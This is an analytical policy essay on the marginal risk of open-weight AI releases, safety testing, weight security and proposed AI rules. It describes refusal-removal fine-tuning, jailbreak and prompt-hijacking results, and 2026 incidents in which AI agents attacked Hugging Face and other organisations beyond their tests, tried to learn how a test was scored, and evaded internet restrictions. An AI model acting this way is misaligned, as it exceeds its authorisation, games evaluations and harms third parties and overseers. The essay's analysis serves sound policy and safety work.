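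How much risk a release adds depends on what attackers can already download. Suppose 1,000 people try to break into hospital networks each year, and 20 succeed with the tools they have. A developer then releases the weights of a model that, with its refusals removed, would let 50 succeed. If nothing comparable is available, the release adds 30 break-ins a year. If attackers can already download another model that lets 48 succeed, the same release adds only two.

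The estimated risk of an open release also depends on whether the analyst accounts for closed models' safeguards. Suppose an existing closed model would get 50 attackers in if it had no safeguards, but its filters and account bans hold the number to 25. Releasing an equally capable open-weight model would then lead to 25 more break-ins, which an analyst who compared only the two models' abilities would miss. An open-weight model that only catches up with a closed one can therefore be dangerous, and it adds more danger the better the closed model's safeguards work.

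Comparing each release only with the previous one also lets the total risk grow through small steps. If ten developers in turn publish models that each let three more attackers break in than the last, every developer can truthfully claim a small marginal risk while break-ins rise from 20 to 50. The order of release would also decide who fails. A regulator that acted in time would block the first developer to try to publish a dangerous model, but if it acted too late, a competitor with an identical model could pass a month later. A regulator could deal with the gradual rise by fixing the baseline at some date, or by adding a limit on the total danger.

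### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, had to make this comparison before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could train the model to a level of ability that the company calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

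In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could continue training gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Then they used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

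The training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model no longer refused. Even so, the trained model beat o3, an older closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and by a single point. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The extra training barely helped in hacking. Every version scored below o3, and no model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints.

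Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI published the model. Their method has biases in both directions. They gave the special training only to gpt-oss, which understates what attackers could do with the other open-weight models and so exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. But they also compared it with a version of o3 that had no refusals, to represent what a determined attacker might get from the public service. If o3's safeguards keep attackers from getting that much, the comparison makes gpt-oss look safer than it is. OpenAI, which was deciding whether to release the model, also ran most of the tests, although outsiders can now repeat them on the published weights.

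On this evidence, gpt-oss would probably have passed the imaginary law's test with its refusals removed. OpenAI would have paid for an expensive examination but kept its product. But that result is now old, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. They also warned developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level in small steps.

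A developer might not have to choose between releasing weights and safety if it keeps dangerous material out of the training data. Users can remove a model's refusals, but restoring knowledge the model never acquired is harder. O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering the data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If this works well enough, an open-weight developer can pass a strict safety test and still release the weights.

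OpenAI's experience with filtering is less encouraging. It had removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several broader biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected the cut to make gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same reduction, but the two performed about equally well. This is a weak test of filtering, since halving a dataset leaves much of its content in place and the models may differ in other ways. Filtering also can't stop a model with a web browser from looking things up, and browsing accounted for part of the improvement that Wallace and colleagues achieved.

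### How far open-weight models trail

The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and two governments have measured how far they trail the best closed ones. The measurements come from Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Both look for older closed models that score about as well as a new open-weight model and count the months between the release dates.

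CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. By April 2026, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model yet. AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 only on cyber tasks. In the table, the "Opus" models are Anthropic's and the "GPT" models are OpenAI's.

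| Open-weight model | Tester | Type of test | Similar closed model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several fields combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
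| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert difficulty and included finding flaws in software and breaking codes. The simulated networks required a model to carry out a whole attack. In one, "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to a corporate network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

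AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 7-month figure comes from GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse on "The Last Ones", scoring below a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their full abilities.

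The measured gap between open and closed models can depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results placed V4 Pro level with closed models about two months older. CAISI found an eight-month gap using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make the gap look small, even though a small gap also makes its model look more dangerous.

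The newest government evaluation covers Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome was being able to run code of the model's choice, which K3 never achieved and the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the flaws.

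K3 is still well behind on these tests, but it can do things that no open-weight model could a few months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern on a different set of long hacking tasks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on them at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and now K3 has too.

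AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The value of that time depends on how dangerous the closed models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November, although AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

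The danger from open weights changes with each generation of models. A rule that treated every open-weight model as a threat would have burdened many developers whose releases added almost no risk, but an exemption for all of them would soon have covered models that can carry out a simple network attack.

### Openness, weak safeguards and country of origin

The leading open-weight models also tend to have weak safeguards and to come from China, so it is hard to tell which of these traits causes a bad result. NIST's best-known comparison, from September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. Testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's refusals. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with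 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models himself, called NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek protectionism. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he attributes the result to DeepSeek's lower spending on safety training and complains that NIST didn't compare DeepSeek's models with other open ones. NIST did leave out Meta's Llama and several other well-known open models, but the four American models it tested included gpt-oss, whose weights are public.

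That detail counts against openness as the explanation. If all four American models contributed equally to the 8% average, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models, which makes it even less likely that one of them failed badly. Hartford describes gpt-oss as "hilariously easy to jailbreak", which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless he used different methods. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI trained its open-weight model to refuse more firmly than DeepSeek did.

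Chinese models also vary in how firmly they refuse harmful requests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University modified a DeepSeek model and say it blocks nearly all common threats. Kimi K3's case suggests that closed access doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. When UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment on 23 July, Moonshot was offering the model as a service and was due to release the weights by the 27th. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

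The GLM-5.2 evaluation is less useful for separating the effects of openness and country of origin, because all the American models in it were closed and all the open-weight ones were Chinese. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, including filters on the companies' servers. It tested the open-weight models with only their built-in refusals, since someone running a private copy gets only those. This is a sensible way to compare what users can do, but part of the difference in results comes from openness and would remain even if every company trained its models equally well.

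Refusal scores also mean less for an open-weight model, because a malicious user can remove the refusals. CAISI points this out and treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. Improving refusals makes misuse harder for everyone who depends on a closed developer's service, but in an open-weight model it mainly protects people who never wanted to remove them.

Honest users of a downloaded model still benefit from its defences, particularly its resistance to *agent hijacking*, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document for someone else's AI system to follow. NIST found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. An honest company does not want to remove the defences of a model it downloads, so the test is still useful for judging the danger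 to that company.

One of NIST's findings seems to follow from the models' country of origin. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. Hartford accepts that Chinese data and censorship laws cause this, but denies that it is a security vulnerability. Either way, the finding doesn't bear on whether a model helps with a bioweapon.

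Just Security, an online journal, published a proposal to test all models against the same standards, whether they are open or closed, American or foreign. The proposal predicts that no existing Chinese model would pass. The burden would be risk-targeted even if only Chinese models failed, provided that an American model with the same weaknesses also failed. But testing resistance to jailbreaks, one of the proposed criteria, can't show what a malicious user could do with an open-weight model after removing its refusals, so the standards would also need a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

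### What openness gives defenders and researchers

Releasing model weights has benefits that a rule against it can remove. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. A business can adapt the model to its work and rely on it for years, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. AISI lists these advantages alongside the risks, and notes that its own researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work.

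Many outside researchers also need access to model weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes studies that put questions to a model from those that retrain it or examine its internal workings. Researchers can question a closed model through its developer's service, but these services offer very limited access for retraining or examination. Most of the retraining and examination studies that CSET assessed needed the weights.

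Public weights also reduce a regulator's dependence on the company it regulates. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without using Z.ai's service. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, CAISI needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. Pesticide makers could shape their regulator's decisions by withholding data about their products. An open-weight developer can't do the same to a regulator that has its own copy of the model, though it can still withhold information about how it trained the model.

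An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues more broadly that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 gives this argument some support. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test, closed models reportedly refused to help its staff respond, so they used an open-weight model instead. Requests from a defender analysing an attack can look much like requests from the attacker. A closed developer could give security teams access to a less restricted model, but a team that hasn't arranged this in advance may have to wait for approval during an attack.

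The size of these benefits also depends on what is already available. A new open-weight model that is barely better than the last one adds little danger and little benefit for defenders, while a much better one may add a lot of both. Researchers who study how models work, and hospitals that want to summarise their records privately, can often use an older model, so they would keep most of the benefits they have now under a rule that delays only the most capable releases. Defenders facing attackers who use newer closed models would lose more.

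### Why cyber and biology may need different rules

The effect of public release on defenders depends heavily on the type of attack. A software owner can run a model that finds flaws before attackers do, fix what it finds, and send the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. This advantage is smaller in practice because many organisations install fixes late or run old systems that nobody maintains. Still, the model's ability to find flaws is worth less to an attacker once defenders have used it on their own software.

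Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of their professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed on a copy of some public software, but failures on a live network might set off alarms. Defenders can privately make as many attempts as they like on their own networks. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts looks more worrying in a simulation without alarms or active defenders. If each attempt really had a 10% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

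Cheap models make repeated attempts easier. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run the weaker model about 70 times for the same money. Defenders save as much per run, and who gains more probably depends on whether the target has staff who can act on what the model finds, which a large bank does and a small town's water company may not.

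Defenders have fewer ways to use the same ability in biology than in software. They have to design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, and a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't speed up most of that work. A few months' warning would often be enough to fix a software flaw but not to protect a population from a disease. People also remain vulnerable to the same pathogen for years, so the permanence of an open release does more harm than it does in software.

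Hacking tools can carry out an attack directly, but advice about a pathogen is useless without materials, equipment and laboratory skill. OpenAI's tests reflect this difference. Its biology threshold concerns help for novices, while Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from skilled attackers using AI to work on a larger scale. With the same quality of AI help, a biological attack may therefore be less likely than a cyberattack, but the damage could be much harder to contain.

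These differences affect *calibration*, which means matching a duty's strictness to the measured size of the danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would base the strictness on how a release compares with the best closed models, and reserve the most intensive testing for releases that exceed them. This works fairly well for hacking, because defenders can use the closed models while the open ones catch up. In biology, however, an open-weight model could trail the best closed models by six months and still be the first to give novices dangerous help without a filter. Delaying such a model's release by a few months would achieve little unless somebody used the time to prepare vaccines or to stop suppliers from selling the ingredients.

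## Risks that come from weak security and missing safety tests

A closed model's filters and account bans protect the public only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those protections, and it may be more capable than any model the public can download. Defenders and researchers don't get a copy, and the developer may not notice the theft for some time. However, a thief might keep the model private, whereas a deliberate release makes it available to everyone.

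A closed model's safety advantage over an open-weight one depends on how likely somebody is to steal it. In an invented example, an open-weight release adds 30 break-ins a year, while a stronger closed model would add 200 if stolen. The closed model adds an average of 10 break-ins a year if the chance of theft is 5%, but 50 if the chance is 25%, in which case the closed developer poses the greater danger.

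### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each could probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. SL3 should also stop organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and SL5 is meant to stop the operations those hackers treat as a top priority. Detailed requirements for SL5 are still new, and the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version.

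Some developers have tied their promises to this scale, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Google DeepMind's published policy recommends a level it calls SL2+ for models that could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. Under this policy, a model that helps with weapons could have less protection than RAND considers necessary against a crime syndicate. Google also adopted the goals of RAND's levels without the specific measures RAND lists, which makes its compliance harder to check.

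Outsiders have verified very little about how well developers protect their model weights. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, left weight security out of its grades because companies rarely disclose it. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although the speaker expected them to move the weights into data centres. Companies have a good reason to keep their defences secret, since publishing the details would help thieves. But an auditor could confirm that a company meets SL3 without publishing how. Until one does, the public can't check a developer's claim that its rivals' security is worse than its own.

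Thieves can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five further levels for protecting this knowledge, which is harder to secure than weights because an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. A careless developer could therefore help others build a dangerous model even if its own weights are never stolen.

Stricter rules on weight security would burden closed developers the most, because an open-weight developer has little to guard once it has published its weights. A closed developer that campaigns for such rules can't be doing it to burden open-weight competitors, though it might still hope to burden closed competitors whose security is worse than its own.

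### What a skipped test leaves unknown

Skipping a safety test doesn't make a model more dangerous, but it means that nobody learns about any danger in time. Suppose that five of every 100 new models could help someone make a biological weapon, and that a good test catches four of the five. If every developer tests its models and holds back those that fail, one dangerous model reaches the public instead of five. Most untested models would still be harmless, so a skipped test alone wouldn't justify calling a particular model dangerous, but it would still be reasonable to demand the test.

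A careless developer saves time by skipping safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. If a model would sell for 30 weeks before a better one replaced it, a three-week delay would shorten its time on the market by a tenth. A competitor that skips the test can also reach customers first. A law that required every developer to test would remove this disadvantage.

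Skipping tests can make a company look safer than its competitors. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and treated it as "High" in both biology and hacking, the rating that triggers extra safeguards. Meta found that its Muse Spark model, before safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable risk assessment from DeepSeek for its V4 model, so DeepSeek would look safest of the three to anyone who compared only the dangers each company reported.

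Closed developers have also released models without telling the public what their tests found. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 63 British parliamentarians, accuses Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and a month later published a short document with no substantive detail about outside testing. This account comes from an opponent, as PauseAI UK campaigns against companies like Google. The missing report also doesn't show that Google skipped the tests, because a company can test a model thoroughly and publish late, but a customer or regulator in April 2025 could not have told which had happened.

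The gaps at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are larger. Its report on Grok 4.1, another closed model, didn't specify any outside testing before release, and one of the index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether the model could speed up AI research. Even OpenAI, which the reviewers rated highest for risk assessment, said outside testers finished testing its model only after its staff had used it widely for some time.

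### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Its staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 a C. The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

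| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Outside safety tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | UK AISI, CAISI, and several private testers |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Three private testers |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Several private testers |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | None, by its own account |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | None made public |
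| xAI | 0.65 | D- | None specified |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | None made public |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None made public |

The developers known for open models scored badly. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* counts Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in this group, and their scores average 0.64. But xAI scored 0.65 with a closed model, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee careful practice. Country doesn't explain the results either, because the three companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French.

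Mistral told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models. It has a point about some of the criteria. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from disabling safeguards through further training, which a company that publishes its weights can hardly do. That makes open models more dangerous, but it results from openness and is little evidence of how careful Mistral is. Other indicators are only weakly related to danger. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

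The index also favours companies that publish a lot. Chinese developers must file information with the state and pass its security assessments, and may do more than their English-language documents show. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to reduce this problem. But the summary also says that no binding national rule in China dealt explicitly with the most severe risks, so the official assessments may not cover the tests missing from the table.

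The index grades what companies do rather than how dangerous they are, so a careless company with a weak model may get a low grade but harm nobody. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. A regulator would need to combine a company's grade with tests of its models, such as those CAISI and AISI ran on the open-weight models from China.

Other ratings can add less evidence than they appear to. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' published safety policies, but the Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two ratings wouldn't be independent checks even if they agreed. Counting policies is even less informative. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had a framework describing how they intend to test their models and limit the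 risks, more than double the number a year earlier. Five of the nine companies in the index had published a framework, and xAI was one of the five.

The grades support a modest version of the claim that rivals are more careless. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested and disclosed more than the other six companies, and the difference is too large to come from a few odd indicators. But no company scored above a C+, and the institute found none that had hired independent experts to check its safety evaluations. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

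### Whether the proposers meet their own standards

Anthropic asks governments to require outside audits. The index credits it with a commitment to third-party audits, but one reviewer wrote that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The index lists UK AISI as the only outside body that tested Opus 4.7 before release, and Anthropic could review the testers' findings before they were published. OpenAI gave more organisations access and offered to pay its testers, though payment never depended on the result. The two governments' institutes and the non-profit METR had no financial ties to OpenAI.

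In its safety policy, Anthropic separates what it promises from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, the promises are less ambitious. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that neither use of its products nor theft of its model weights would make individuals and small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known types of weapons, Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. A company can honestly want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone, because acting alone might lose it customers and achieve little. But it can't cite the stricter standard as evidence that it is already safer than its rivals.

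Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, but dropped the pledge when it revised its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

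Anthropic's policy now lets the company justify a release partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors. If this comparison plays a major role, the board and a trust that oversees the company must approve. OpenAI may relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must then say publicly what it is doing, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and not raise the overall risk of severe harm. This is the marginal-risk argument that open-weight developers use, and it lets the total danger grow in small steps here as well.

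A company in this position has a coherent reason to want a law, since a binding rule would stop its competitors from taking the lead while it paused. A sincere company could give that reason, and so could one that just wants to avoid the expense of pausing. The old pledge would have helped distinguish the two, because keeping it would have cost money when no law required it.

People who support regulation don't always follow good practice. Musk personally backed SB 1047, a California safety bill, while his company, xAI, earned a failing grade. That grade didn't make the bill worse, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from his support about how xAI tests its models.

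### The incidents of 2026

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

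Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first breach to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The same month, the Associated Press (AP) reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. By December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) was treating models' unauthorised cyberattacks as a familiar reason for Congress to act.

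UK AISI's tests suggest that faulty test setups weren't the whole problem. According to a Next Web report from September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are more relevant to what happens inside a company, where staff often switch such filters off to measure a model's full abilities. They don't show what customers could make the model do, because the filters would have been on for the public.

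Keeping the weights private did nothing to prevent these attacks, because the models were running on behalf of their own developers. No outsider had stolen, downloaded or jailbroken them. An open-weight developer that runs capable agents before publishing them faces the same danger. It is hard to know whether one has had similar accidents, because a company may not notice an attack if it doesn't monitor its agents, or may notice and keep quiet. Testing a model's hacking ability creates some of this risk. A developer that skips the tests avoids accidents during them, but it may publish a model that later attacks people.

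The incidents also show how little a rating based on public information can reveal. At least one of Anthropic's break-ins happened before the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the company disclosed it on 30 July, after receiving the highest overall grade. The reviewers had criticised the whole industry for examining the risks of internal use too little, and that criticism was a better guide to the summer's events than the ranking.

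These incidents would refute any claim by Anthropic or OpenAI that the danger lies only with its rivals. They don't refute the narrower claim that some rivals release dangerous models, guard them badly or fail to test them. For example, DeepSeek's risk assessment is missing regardless of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A proposer's own accidents are a good reason to apply the rule to the proposer too, but they don't show that its rivals should be exempt.

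The accidents change what a critic should infer from a proposal that burdens only rivals, because a sincere company with serious dangers of its own would be more likely to propose rules that also covered those dangers. In the earlier invented example, if the dangers are about equal on both sides, the probability that the company is seeking an advantage is 75% rather than 53%. Critics should check whether a developer's proposals cover hazardous use inside the company as well as public releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft SAFE AI Act covers both, and that government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally.

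### The developers' replies

The developers answer that they disclosed what happened, stopped work while they fixed it and accepted new controls. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting its own break-ins, as does OpenAI for publishing a technical report alongside METR's findings. OpenAI deserves less credit for the first discovery, because Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A regulator that punished disclosure heavily would also discourage companies from looking for problems and give an advantage to those that already disclose little.

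In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

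The pauses should count in the companies' favour under the cost-incidence test, because the companies gave up time and revenue before any law made them. But the pauses are better evidence that the developers took the danger seriously than that they had it under control, because OpenAI's first pause didn't prevent the September incident, and in each case the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

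New controls would be more convincing if outsiders could check them. In September, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The heads of both companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that, according to AP, includes internal and external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. How much these auditors can establish will depend on their access. Auditors who read only a company's finished reports would have the same problem as the index's reviewers. If they can also inspect security systems and records of internal tests, they could check whether the weights are safe from theft and whether agents are staying inside the environments their developers put them in.

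## How the parts of a rule decide who pays

A rule's *trigger* is the legal condition that determines which developers it covers. The burden on a covered developer then depends on its duties, any exemption it can claim, and whether anyone can enforce the rule against it. A rule with a fair trigger can still contain a duty that only some developers can meet, so a critic who wants to know why a burden falls on a particular developer has to look at more than the trigger.

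Most of the American rules below are still proposals, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then hold majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Origin and openness

The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 has two triggers, since a model must be both Chinese and open-weight for the bill to apply. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota formally introduced it on 1 October. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would bar these models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

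A Chinese developer can't escape the first trigger by improving its model or passing a test, while an American model with the same weaknesses could stay on every government device. The burden is therefore rival-targeted unless Chinese origin is itself a danger. It may be a danger in government use, since Beijing could press a developer to hide harmful behaviour in a model that American officials rely on. A law that named one company would need the same kind of justification. The Act would not reduce the risk of bioweapons, because a criminal could still download the model at home.

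Some of the cost would fall on American companies. A startup in Ohio that built its product on DeepSeek's weights would have to switch models or give up its government customers. The Act as MeriTalk describes it wouldn't cover a closed Chinese service, even though officials using one would send their questions to the developer's servers. Other rules may already keep such services off government devices. If they don't, it is strange for a law about espionage to cover only open models.

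A trigger based on openness alone would cover a university that publishes a small, harmless model but exempt a closed developer whose powerful model is easy to steal.

### Size

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, sorts companies by training compute and revenue. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer has heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

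Revenue is a good measure of what a company can afford but a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing from a model that criminals find very useful. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 partly addresses this. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would apply to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test would cover a rich laboratory without customers, but it might not cover one that built a similar model cheaply through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

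Sacks complained that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's later draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If the bill keeps these financial conditions, a startup with low revenue and a small research budget can cross the computing threshold and remain exempt. If the bill covers companies based on computing alone, Sacks is right that it would reach more of them every year as computing gets cheaper.

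Where a law puts its revenue test also affects who pays. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer itself. A company below the threshold would then presumably escape even the basic duties. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, based its basic definition on computing alone. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

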